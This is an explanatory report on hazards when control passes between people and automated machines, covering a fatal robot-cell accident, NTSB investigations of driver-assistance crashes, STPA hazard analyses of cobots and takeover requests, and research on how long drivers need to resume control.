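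The transfer that killed her was an activation, in which a robot resumed control of its own motion with people in its path. It followed an incomplete takeover, because the group had walked in and taken over the space without taking control of the robots' motion. A fault had stopped the machinery, and nobody had made sure that it would stay stopped.

Complacency fits the evidence better than the possibility that the workers mistook a stationary robot for one that was off. The US Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports at least five entries without lockout in the 15 minutes before the accident, all in front of supervisors. None of those entries caused harm, and repeated experiences like this lead people to believe that a precaution is unnecessary.

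Workers could reach some of the sensors from the front of a cell, where a light curtain would stop the robot if someone leaned in. The sensor Elsea was trying to clear was further inside, beyond the light curtain's protection. There, only the padlock could prevent a restart, and only if people remembered to use it.

Merat and Louw describe factory floors as static places, where the user starts and stops the task and a late transfer does no harm. This is roughly true of takeovers, since a stopped robot can usually wait, but not of activation. At Ajin, the robot struck Elsea less than two minutes after the group gathered at the cell.

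### Accident counts

To compare the danger of fault clearing with that of normal running, an assessor needs to know how many injuries happen during each and how many hours people spend on each. One death, or a count of injuries alone, is not enough. In a fenced cell, nobody should be within reach of the robot during normal running, so nearly all the exposure comes during set-up, maintenance, fault clearing and restart. Most injuries can be expected then, even if each entry is fairly safe. Where people and robots share a cell all day, people are also exposed during normal running, so the proportions of injuries from one kind of cell don't apply to the other.

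What an assessor can do is count entries. At Ajin, work that a designer might have filed under "exceptional" was happening every few minutes.

Crash counts for cars are unreliable. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. NTSB concludes that the national database probably misses some crashes, and it would be unwise to calculate a crash rate from it.

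### How people use supervised systems now

Studies of ordinary drivers give a better idea of how common inattention is. In a 2025 study cited by NTSB, Mueller and colleagues followed people using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. On average, the drivers triggered a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. Other research in NTSB's review found that drivers look away for longer, and use their phones and screens more, when a Level 2 system is on than when they drive without it.

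Some people now use these systems for most of their driving. The figure in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) is one San Francisco Uber driver's estimate of his own use, so it can't be generalized to other owners. His driving score in Uber's app, which measures things like braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98% with the system. The smoother ride benefits his passengers, but it is not evidence that he is ready to take over, and it probably gives him another reason to trust the car.

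Others use the system to help with something they find difficult. Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and says her car saved a pedestrian. She may well be right, but her poor night vision also makes it harder for her to notice anything the car misses.

### Are these just individual mistakes?

These accidents can easily be blamed on careless people. One driver was drunk, speeding and probably on her phone. Another was looking at a map. The workers at Ajin ignored a written rule that would have saved a life. In a statement carried by KTVZ, a US television station, Ford pointed out that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each Ford crash.

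The objection is strongest for the Philadelphia crash. Newsday reported that the driver was later charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and someone that drunk and driving that fast might have crashed any car.

It is weaker as a general explanation, because the same mistake keeps recurring. In every earlier crash involving a Level 2 system that NTSB investigated, the probable causes included a driver who was inattentive or distracted because they relied too much on the automation. Ignorance doesn't explain the mistake either, since the San Antonio driver, as far as NTSB could tell, understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do.

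People's behaviour also changes with the design. A 2024 study by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. Differences between buyers could explain part of that gap, since people who want a self-driving car may choose a brand that seems to offer one. Reagan and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by comparing two systems from the same manufacturer. They found that drivers did considerably more unrelated activities with the later system because it could steer for longer without a break. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura found that drivers stayed more engaged when the car shared the steering with them and kept to its lane less precisely.

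The way the plant was run contributed to the accident at Ajin. Managers had received written warnings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 that workers were skipping lockout and that nobody was enforcing it. A new employee saw her supervisors walk in without padlocks and learned the procedure as the plant actually practised it.

None of this makes the individuals blameless, but how to divide the responsibility is a separate question. An assessor should treat a supervisor whose attention drifts as a normal operating condition, like rain or worn lane markings. Bainbridge argued that when a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. An attentive driver in San Antonio would have had about 12 seconds to respond, but the rule still applies there if the assessor assumes a driver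 who looks up for less than half a second at a time. The NTSB makes the milder request that US guidelines cap the speed of these systems at what the car's sensors, brakes and driver monitoring can handle together.

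## Finding the hazards of each transfer

Once the inventory is complete, an assessor can go through it row by row and work out how each transfer could hurt someone. The search needs to go beyond the component failures that engineers often start with, such as a blind sensor or a stuck relay, because a hand-over can fail even when the person and the machine both do what the designers expected.

The San Antonio crash came close to this. The cruise control and the driver-monitoring camera worked as Ford designed them, and the driver kept glancing up, as many drivers do. An engineer looking beforehand for components that could fail would probably not have foreseen this crash.

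### Why a search for broken parts is not enough

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers only hazards that come from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety*, also question the way it rates risk:

R = F(f, C, S)

Here f is how often the hazardous event occurs, S is how severe the harm would be, and C is controllability, meaning how well the people in danger can avoid the harm by reacting correctly and in time. A fault therefore gets a lower risk rating if an ordinary driver could correct it. That is reasonable when the driver has her hands on the wheel and will feel the car pull to one side, but much less so when she has been reading for twenty minutes. The same fault may therefore need a higher risk rating once the car does the steering.

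Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, points out that the safety analysis contradicts one of the main arguments for automation, which is that drivers make mistakes. The analysis relies on the driver as the last protection and assumes that more than 90% of drivers will keep control except in difficult situations.

A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that cause harm when nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't make out a faded line. Its users still have to identify the dangerous situations themselves, starting from prior knowledge and data from the road.

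Research on robot safety has a similar gap. In *Teaming with industrial cobots*, Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that it concentrates on speed, kinetic energy and the distance between person and robot. An analysis limited to these leaves out why a worker might step into the arm's path. The cobot standards of the time didn't prescribe a method for finding this out either.

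### Passing a part to a robot

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a control-based method for finding hazards that starts from commands instead of components. Even when every part works, an accident can happen because a person or machine gave the wrong command, or gave the right one too late. Lesage applies STPA in *Considering human/machine interactions* to a generic cobot that takes a component from an operator and processes it.

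The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes everyone wants to avoid, and hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Lesage's hazards relate to injury to operators, damage to equipment or assemblies, and long interruptions of work. Including interruptions can also help protect people, because workers go in to fix a stalled machine, as happened at Ajin.

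The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The operator and the robot's controller each have a box, so the analyst has to consider what the operator can command, what he can see and what he might wrongly believe.

The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe, using four prompts. A command may be missing when the situation calls for it, or present when it is dangerous. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop too soon or go on too long. STPA users call the results unsafe control actions. For the robot's grip on the component, Lesage gives these examples:

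| Prompt | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The robot does not grab a component that the operator is offering in the hand-over position | The production line stalls |
| Wrongly given | The robot grabs the component while it is moving fast | Robot and person come closer than the minimum separation |
| Mistimed | The robot grabs the component before the operator has let go | The operator is in a dangerous area |
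| Wrong duration | The robot releases the component too early, before it is secure | The component is loose during the operation |

For each unsafe control action, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, the ways it could come about. The robot might let go too early because the component is too heavy, slippery or the wrong shape. Whoever set up the robot may have left out a check that the component is secure, or assumed a different type of component. None of these causes involves a broken part. If the robot moves into position despite an obstruction, the cause could be a faulty sensor, which a conventional analysis would find, or nobody may have installed a sensor there.

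Finally, the analyst writes safety constraints, the rules the design must satisfy. In Lesage's example, components must be secure during transport, processing and handover.

The last two rows of the table conflict. If the robot may not grab the component until the operator has let go, and the operator may not let go until the robot has a secure grip, a component in mid-air can never change hands. A designer can avoid the problem by providing a place where the operator can put the component down and step back before the robot touches it. Otherwise, the two grips have to overlap for a moment, as they do when people pass things to each other. The constraint then has to be more precise. The robot may close its gripper while the operator is still holding on, but only where it can't trap the operator's fingers, and it must not move off until the operator has let go.

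How much each failure matters depends on the component. If the robot drops a light plastic panel, someone has to fetch another, but a dropped 20 kg flywheel cover can break someone's foot.

Lesage also applies the prompts to what people do. One unsafe control action is failing to train an operator for a specialised job, so he doesn't recognise the robot's cues or know which areas are safe. A possible cause is that nobody noticed he needed training, because he has just started, has moved from another job or has no training record. An analyst at Ajin could have added the example that supervisors set as another cause.

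### Asking a driver to take over

Monkhouse applies the same prompts to automated lane-keeping systems, the Level 3 motorway feature that UN Regulation No. 157 covers. She counted at least 5 clauses in the regulation on whether the driver is available and aware, and 19 on the transition of control. The table summarizes her analysis of the takeover request.

| Prompt | What goes wrong | Possible causes | Constraint |
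|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The lane ahead is closed and the car makes no request | The map is out of date, or the system can't read the electronic sign | Detect the end of the lane and hand over a set distance before it |
| Wrongly given | The driver doesn't act on the request, so the car stops in its lane and another vehicle may hit it from behind | Sunlight hides the message, or she doesn't know that she has to acknowledge it | Give every warning by both sound and sight |
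| Mistimed | The request comes too late for her to take over before the car leaves its operational design domain | Poor light or busy traffic slows her down | Keep driving for a set time after the request, and for longer in traffic or bad conditions |
| Wrong duration | The request ends before she has recognised it | The monitoring system wrongly rates her as ready | Keep driving until she has been available for a set time and has acknowledged the request |

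The "wrongly given" row is slightly odd because the car may have been right to make the request. The request is unsafe because it depends on a driver who doesn't respond. The car then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a safer state, usually by stopping.

Monkhouse also writes "x s" or "x m" in many places where the design needs a number. An analyst can use STPA to establish that the car must keep driving for a while after the request, but the number of seconds has to come from measurements of drivers.

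Monkhouse finds some takeover hazards only by applying the prompts to steering and speed. Suppose the car is braking behind a slower vehicle when control passes to the driver. She is awake and has acknowledged the request, but she doesn't know how hard the car was braking, so the braking eases off and she hits the vehicle in front. She might also press the accelerator by mistake in her hurry to brake, or turn the wheel too far after a long time without steering.

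Monkhouse's constraints limit how sharply the car responds to the driver's first steering input. She also wants the driver to feel, through the controls, how much the car is doing before it hands over the task. An assessor who had analysed only the request would have missed both points, so the prompts need to cover every command that passes between the car and the driver during the transition.

### Who does the task, who monitors it and who keeps it safe

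Monkhouse based this work on the enhanced vehicle control model that she had developed with Habli and McDermid. They took an older industry diagram that showed the driver's control of the car as a single box, and replaced the box with three levels from a 1985 model by John Michon. Strategy covers choices such as the route. Manoeuvring covers tasks that take a few seconds, such as negotiating a junction. Control covers steering, braking and accelerating, which people do largely without thinking. The driver, the automation or both can act at each level.

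They also added blocks for what each party senses, the picture of the road it builds from this, and the errors that show up when new information doesn't fit the picture. These blocks help an analyst notice when the driver and the car have different pictures of the road.

When a car is about to cut in from the next lane, an attentive driver notices small visual cues and cancels the cruise control early. Adaptive cruise control may not respond until the other car is well into the lane. By then, stopping in time may require more braking than the system can command, so the driver has to take over. The driver and the system have both worked as expected, but the driver faces a worse situation than if she had been driving all along.

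For each driving task, Monkhouse and colleagues record who does it, who monitors it and who is responsible for its safety. They tried this on three features with increasing automation. One result was that after adaptive cruise control has stopped the car, the driver has to press a button before it will pull away. The radar might have missed a pedestrian in front, and the driver might have turned to something else while the car stood still. Restarting a robot poses much the same problem, and in both cases the button helps only if the person pressing it looks first.

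They also found that the standard list of driving tasks had no entry for using the automation appropriately or for monitoring it, though both can be difficult. Audi offered traffic jam assistance on two models, the Q2 and the Q7, but only the Q7 could follow a line of cars around a stranded vehicle. A driver who switched from the Q7 could easily expect too much of the Q2.

The 2020 model had no way of representing time. In her later thesis, Monkhouse included time in a version of STPA for shared control. The analyst fills in the table of responsibilities, then concentrates on the commands that the person and the automation share. The analyst uses the same four prompts, but also asks what the person believes and how long they need to interpret an event, choose a response and carry it out.

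Monkhouse analysed a Level 2 feature that steers and controls speed on motorways. In one scenario, the driver sees an object in the road far ahead, feels the steering wheel move and assumes that the car is steering around the object, when it is only keeping to its lane. In another, she nudges the wheel by accident and the car treats this as an override, so it stops steering although she did not mean to take over. The resulting constraints are that the design must specify how hard and how long the driver must push the wheel to cancel the system, and that the system's state must always be obvious to her.

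Monkhouse also disagrees with the usual way of drawing the person in STPA, as an operator at the top of the diagram who gives orders to the machine. That suits a driver choosing a route but works less well when she and the car are both steering, so Monkhouse places them together within each level. The same would make sense for a worker guiding a robot arm while its motors carry the load.

### A cobot that changes modes

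Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021), in *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application*, used ordinary STPA on a more complicated robot, a heavy-duty arm on a mobile base. The base has three modes:

- In Mode 1, it drives itself from one task to the next.
- In Mode 2, it stays still while the operator guides the arm by hand to pick up heavy objects.
- In Mode 3, it follows the operator sideways while he drills a row of holes in a concrete structure.

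The operator guides the arm by two handles, and the robot detects his presence when he grips both. The hazards include the base moving while he is picking something up and not adapting to the current mode.

Adriaensen and colleagues combined each command to the base with different circumstances, such as whether the operator is close and whether the mode is the expected one. In one combination that is particularly relevant to hand-overs, the base is in the wrong mode and starts to move sideways towards someone, and the safety stop halts it. The operator then sees a motionless base, as he would in Mode 2. The safety stop has protected him but also hidden the fault, which will become apparent only when someone releases the stop.

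A warning light would help if the operator could see it from the handles. Adriaensen and colleagues also suggest locking the arm during a safety stop. The arm moves freely in Mode 2, so the operator would feel the difference as soon as he tried to move it.

Another danger arises during drilling, when the operator has his back to the base and the arm reaches over him from behind. If the base can steer in any direction when it should only move sideways, it might creep towards him without his noticing. The resulting constraint allows free steering only in Mode 1, no steering in Mode 2 and sideways steering in Mode 3. The analysis was done on paper for one controller on a demonstrator, so it shows that these hazards are possible but not how often they would occur.

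In *Teaming with industrial cobots*, Adriaensen and colleagues argue more broadly that analysts should treat a worker and a cobot as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that perceives, decides and acts towards a goal. The motionless base shows why. The stop worked and the operator interpreted the base sensibly, but the combination left the operator with a false belief about the mode.

Adriaensen and colleagues tried three approaches on a demonstrator: the accident model behind STPA, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), and Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST). FRAM is a method for studying how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause trouble, and EAST is a method for studying how a team of people and machines works together. They found all three useful additions to conventional robot safety work. Monkhouse considered FRAM and EAST for cars but chose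 STPA because it fitted her vehicle model better.

### Unfair transition, mode confusion and stuck in transition

In *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System*, Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson (2017) analysed the exchange of control itself in a Level 4 system and named three risks: unfair transition, mode confusion and stuck in transition.

An unfair transition is best understood as one that gives the task to a party who has not accepted it or can't do it. Stuck in transition means the exchange has started but doesn't finish, so it is unclear who has the task. Mode confusion is a false belief about who is doing what. In *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, the Dutch road safety institute SWOV separates this confusion from mode error, the wrong action it leads to. A driver can be confused for miles before she makes an error, which gives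 the designer some time to correct her belief.

All three can happen in a robot cell:

| Hazard | Car | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair transition | The car returns the steering in a bend to a driver who has not agreed to take it | A colleague restarts the robot while the operator is still walking out |
| Mode confusion | The driver lets go of the wheel because she thinks the system is on | The operator takes a base in a safety stop for one in Mode 2 |
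| Stuck in transition | The driver has started to steer, but the system has not registered this and is steering too | The operator has walked out, but the robot does not respond to the mode-change button |

The stuck robot can be dangerous even though it looks harmless standing still. In the flywheel-cover cell, the light curtain stays muted until the mode change goes through, and the operator's natural reaction is to walk back in to see what is wrong. Handing over an object can also get stuck if the person and the robot both hold on, each waiting for the other to let go.

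Johansson and colleagues then worked out which parts of the car's interface need safety requirements to deal with these risks. Their method can assume that the driver makes one mistake, two or several. In their example, requirements on the sensor and the lock of a control were enough, and the displays needed none.

Suppose the driver activates the system by moving a lever. A sensor registers the lever's position, and a lock holds the lever in place unless the car is ready to drive itself. If she tries to activate the system where it can't work, the lever won't move, and she will notice this even if the dashboard is blank. If she knocks the lever by accident while the car is ready, a designer who assumes only one mistake can count on her to notice and correct it. But a designer who assumes two mistakes has to allow for her not noticing, so the lock must also prevent accidental movements.

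The finding about displays probably doesn't carry over to Level 3. A Level 4 car can keep driving until the driver has completed the exchange, but a Level 3 driver has to notice the takeover request, so Monkhouse sets requirements for the warnings. Adriaensen and colleagues likewise require clear feedback on every mode of their cobot because the operator is standing next to it.

Counting mistakes can also mislead, because one mistake often makes another more likely. Sleepiness may cause a driver both to knock the lever and to miss the result. At Ajin, workers and supervisors skipped the lockout together, so an assessor who had assumed one mistake at a time would have greatly underestimated the risk. A designer who expects several mistakes needs a lock that engages by itself, unlike Ajin's padlocks, which workers had to fit by hand.

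### What the analysts can't guarantee

Lesage notes that no criterion exists for deciding when a list of unsafe control actions or causes is complete. An analyst can answer every prompt and still omit someone from the control structure, such as a colleague at the second gate. Warg (2020) reports that completeness was also a research question for ESPLANADE, a Swedish project on automated driving that ran from 2017 to 2020.

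Monkhouse's initial list of the abilities needed to drive a car safely did not include transition of control. She added it after her case studies showed that it was missing.

The number of cases also grows quickly. For just one controller in the mobile cobot, Adriaensen and colleagues describe the situation with six variables, one with three possible values and five with two, which gives 3 × 2⁵ = 96 situations. They consider four commands, each of which the controller can give or not give, so there are 96 × 8 = 768 cases, not counting differences in timing or duration. Their table has 33 rows, some of which cover several cases.

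With so many cases, analysts have to decide which ones deserve attention, and their choices differ. When engineers at Oxbotica, a company that develops self-driving software, filled in Monkhouse's table of responsibilities for their own system, they gave different answers. She couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether some engineers knew the system better than others. She also found that a published analysis of lane centring by Becker and colleagues had left out loss of vehicle stability, which is surprising because the system steers the vehicle.

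Monkhouse had hoped to use that analysis to show that her version of STPA finds hazards that others miss. The two analyses were not comparable, partly because Becker and colleagues had considered only malfunctioning electronics. She did most of the case studies herself and acknowledges a bias towards showing where the method works. Her extra questions are sensible, but there is no good evidence yet that asking them uncovers more hazards than ordinary STPA does.

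Teams can reduce the work by merging prompts that give the same answer, as Monkhouse does when a command that comes too late has the same effect as one that never comes. She also analyses only shared commands, which left two commands and 18 unsafe control actions for the Level 2 motorway feature. However, this misses any hazard in a command she classed as unshared.

Lesage recommends recording how each cause links to the unsafe control action, the hazard and the loss, so that a team can see what to revisit when the design changes. Software tools can maintain these links and help reveal gaps. Because analysts differ, it also seems wise for several people to fill in the table of responsibilities separately and then compare answers. If an engineer and an operator disagree about who is watching for people during a restart, for example, they have probably found a hazard.

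Teams can also divide a large system into smaller ones, but Lesage warns that they may then miss hazards that arise between the parts. In the flywheel-cover cell, one team might analyse the arm and another the light curtain, but someone still has to analyse the operator's walk out of the cell, which involves both.

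## Setting the time a driver needs

Monkhouse left open how many seconds a car must keep driving after a takeover request. Setting that number requires comparing the time budget, which runs from the request until the car can no longer cope, with the takeover time, which runs from the request until the driver has resumed control. The budget has to be longer than the takeover time, but it is less obvious how much longer, or whose takeover time to use.

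Researchers have timed takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, and the average times range from under 1 second to almost 20 seconds. Some of that spread comes from differences in drivers and traffic, but much of it comes from how long the experimenters gave people to take over and what they counted as a takeover. A designer therefore can't simply copy a figure from these studies.

### The stages of a takeover

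Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe a takeover as a sequence that runs from perceiving the request to steering or braking. With the period afterwards added, the sequence looks like this for a driver who has been reading:

| Stage | What the driver does | What a researcher can time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alarm | Nothing directly |
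| Look up | Moves her eyes from the book to the road | First eye movement, or eyes on the road |
| Get hands and feet back | Puts the book down and reaches for the wheel and pedals | First hand movement, or hands on the wheel |
| Understand | Works out that the lane ahead is blocked and who is beside her | A look in the mirror, at best |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | Nothing directly |
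| Act | Steers or brakes | Wheel or pedal passing a set threshold |
| Stabilise | Settles into her lane at a steady speed | Lane position and steering no longer wandering |

The stages overlap, and a driver can easily have both hands on the wheel before she knows what the problem is. ISO's definition of takeover time ends at "the start of manual driving". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that some researchers take this to mean the moment the driver is physically ready to control the car, and others the moment she first makes a deliberate input. If she grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds and starts to steer round the obstacle after 4, her takeover time is 1.5 seconds under the first reading and 4 seconds under the second.

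Liang and colleagues prefer to measure takeover time up to the driver's deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They point to experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed from one traffic situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Measuring only until the hands and feet are ready would therefore miss most of the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one. However, researchers can't use the 2-degree threshold to distinguish a considered steering movement from a startled one.

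A 2014 experiment by Merat and colleagues shows how much the time a driver needs depends on when the measurement ends. Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst (2016), in *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving*, report that 46 experienced drivers in a simulator at 70 mph needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, whether the car handed over at regular intervals or irregularly, when the driver looked away from the road. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, cites the same experiment as finding that drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control at all. He also notes that they got no advance request, which may have slowed them down.

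The driver is already driving for most of the 40 seconds, so on this evidence designers don't need to provide a 40-second time budget. But at 70 mph she travels more than a kilometre before her steering settles, so it would be unwise to plan a takeover just before a sharp bend or a busy junction.

### What makes drivers slower

Zhang and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Theirs covered 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the individual averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To isolate the effect of each factor, they compared conditions within the same experiment:

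| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | At least six studies |
| Holding a device for a side task | +1.33 s | At least six studies |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no side task | +1.19 s | Four or five studies |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | Four or five studies |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | At least six studies |
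| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Four or five studies |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | At least six studies |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | At least six studies |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s | Four or five studies |

Takeover time depends more on what the driver is holding than on what she is looking at. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend against allowing handheld tasks where a takeover could be urgent. They found no clear effect of age, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about seventy. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

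They also fitted a model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. The baseline is 2.15 seconds, for a driver who is doing a hands-free visual task, has no other traffic to consider, and gets an urgent request with a sound. A handheld device multiplies this time by 1.26, and traffic multiplies it by 1.20. A driver holding a phone in traffic would then take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds, if the effects do multiply like this.

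The first row of the table is the hardest for a designer to deal with, because how long a driver takes depends partly on how long she is given. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast people can take over and how fast they think they need to. A driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat. Takeover times measured in emergencies are therefore a poor guide to relaxed transfers, and vice versa.

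Eriksson studied how long drivers take to resume control when they have no deadline, in work he also published with his supervisor, Neville Stanton. He put 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph in moderate traffic. A voice asked them to resume control with no obstacle ahead, and he told them to do so only when they felt it was safe. The median time was 4.57 seconds (range 1.98 to 25.75) when they had only been sitting in the automated car, and 6.06 seconds (range 3.18 to 20.99) when they had been reading a magazine.

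The slowest times don't measure how quickly those drivers could respond, because the drivers were free to wait. But requests to switch control in either direction came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers were well practised and expecting them. A driver who has not had a request for weeks would probably be slower.

He also timed how long drivers took to switch the automation on after hearing that it was available, which earlier researchers had neglected. Drivers typically took a little over 4 seconds, but the slowest took almost 24. Some drivers would therefore still be steering by hand well after they entered a lane reserved for automated cars.

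Two biases make drivers look faster in these figures than they are. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the averages include practised takeovers. Researchers also left out drivers who never responded, since they had no takeover time to average. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, so a developer has to test whether the times hold on real roads. In their review, Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in automated cars being tested in California, with manufacturers' averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But test drivers are presumably watching for trouble, which a Level 3 driver need not do.

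### Recent experiments on traffic, experience and side tasks

*Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 novice and 25 experienced drivers in a simulator at 10 and 30 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers took over sooner in the denser traffic, contrary to earlier findings. The researchers suggest that driving culture may partly explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues compared some traffic with none. A few cars give a driver something to check before acting, whereas a crowded road may make the takeover request feel more urgent.

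There is evidence that people drive worse after taking over in denser traffic. In a simulator experiment with 57 drivers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) found that people braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision as traffic increased from 0 to 20 vehicles per kilometre (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*). Dai and colleagues call the effect of dense traffic potentially protective, but that would be true only if people also drove at least as well after taking over.

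In Dai and colleagues' study, experienced drivers differed from novices mainly in how well they controlled the car. They strayed less from their lane and swerved less violently. The researchers also watched how people moved, and identified turning sharply and taking the wheel with one hand as risky postures because of where they put the driver's body relative to the airbag.

*Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* describes a smaller experiment, in which 18 drivers listened to music, watched entertainment videos or summarised the news. They took over more slowly in town than on the highway. They were slowest to take over and to look back at the road when summarising the news. Zhang and colleagues had found no significant effect of mentally demanding tasks in general, but writing a summary is hard to stop halfway through. The result is a reason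 to test such tasks, but 18 people are too few to base a design figure on.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

The driver in Anhui reacted about a second after the warning and still hit the barrier. He would have been among the best performers in most of these experiments if judged by takeover time alone.

Takeover quality is how well a person drives after taking back control. Common measures are the hardest braking, the largest steering angle, how far the car wanders in its lane, and the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle if it had kept its speed and course. Liang and colleagues reviewed 38 indicators and found no agreed standard. The measures can also conflict. A driver who slams on the brakes may keep a long time to collision, which looks safe in the data, but the braking is unpleasant for her and dangerous for anyone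 behind.

Short takeover times often go with poor quality because both have the same cause, which is too little time. When the obstacle is close, people grab the wheel and act before they have understood the scene. The review lists experiments that compared several budgets, including those by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), Clark and Feng (2017), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024):

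| Experiment | Speed | Budgets tested | Mean takeover times | Budget suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s | At least 7 s |
| Clark and Feng | 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s | 7 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s | At least 8 s |
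| Wu and colleagues | 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s | 15 s |

In most of these studies, drivers took over faster when they had less time, yet the researchers recommended a longer time budget. Seven seconds became the usual figure after Gold and colleagues' experiment, although they had noted that drivers given seven seconds still had poor situation awareness.

The review covers nine experiments that compared time budgets, and in six of them the suggested budget was the longest one tested. An experiment that tests nothing longer than 7 seconds can show that 7 seconds is better than 5, but not that it is enough.

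Among drivers given the same time budget, however, faster takeovers can be better. If everyone has 7 seconds, drivers who take over quickly have more time left for the manoeuvre and tend to do better. This doesn't justify shortening the budget, because drivers would then take over faster but have less time left afterwards.

### Why the average is the wrong design value

Most takeovers are quick, but a few take much longer. Crashes come from these slow takeovers, so the average takeover time, which mainly reflects the quick ones, is a poor guide to crash risk.

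Eriksson's magazine readers can illustrate this. Their median was 6.06 seconds, and the middle half of their times spanned 2.39 seconds. Suppose that the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, in which the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. The time T that covers a given share of takeovers is then

T = 6.06 × e^(0.29z)

where 0.29 is the spread that fits his figures and z is the number of standard deviations for that share: 0 for the median, 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th. Setting the time budget equal to T gives these results:

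| Time budget set at | Time | Takeovers not begun in time, per 1,000 | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.1 s | 500 | 219 m |
| Mean | 6.3 s | 442 | 228 m |
| 95th percentile | 9.8 s | 50 | 353 m |
| 99th percentile | 11.9 s | 10 | 431 m |

A time budget set at the mean takeover time is too short for 44% of takeovers. Eriksson mentions that designers traditionally provide for people between the 5th and 95th percentiles of body size. That range is reasonable for a seat, because a poor fit only causes discomfort. But if the time budget is set at the 95th percentile of takeover times, in 5% of takeovers the driver will not yet have control when the car reaches its limit. If 1,000 cars each made one request a day, even a budget set at the 99th percentile would leave ten drivers a day without enough time.

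The real tail is probably longer than this curve. The slowest reader took 20.99 seconds. Under the curve, a time that long would occur about once in 100,000 takeovers, but Eriksson recorded only about 300 in that condition. Fitting a curve to the middle of the data therefore understates the risk of very long takeover times. Zhang and colleagues observe that accidents may come from times beyond the 99.999th percentile, for example when a driver has fallen asleep. No practical time budget is long enough for that driver, so the car needs a fallback that does not depend on the driver.

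The percentages also count takeovers, so an assessor should find out which drivers made the slow ones. Five slow takeovers in a hundred could mean that every driver is slow occasionally, or that one driver in twenty is slow every time. The second case is worse because the same people face all of the risk, on every trip.

Finally, these readers had no deadline, and people with a 10-second budget would probably hurry more. A developer should measure how long the slowest drivers take when given the same time the car will allow. That requires many more participants than the 20 or so in a typical experiment, which are too few to measure the slowest 1% of drivers.

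### From seconds to metres

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres during a 10-second time budget. Mercedes-Benz allows its drivers 10 seconds, according to Liang (2026) in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*. UN Regulation No. 157 also generally requires a car to wait 10 seconds for the driver before it begins to stop by itself.

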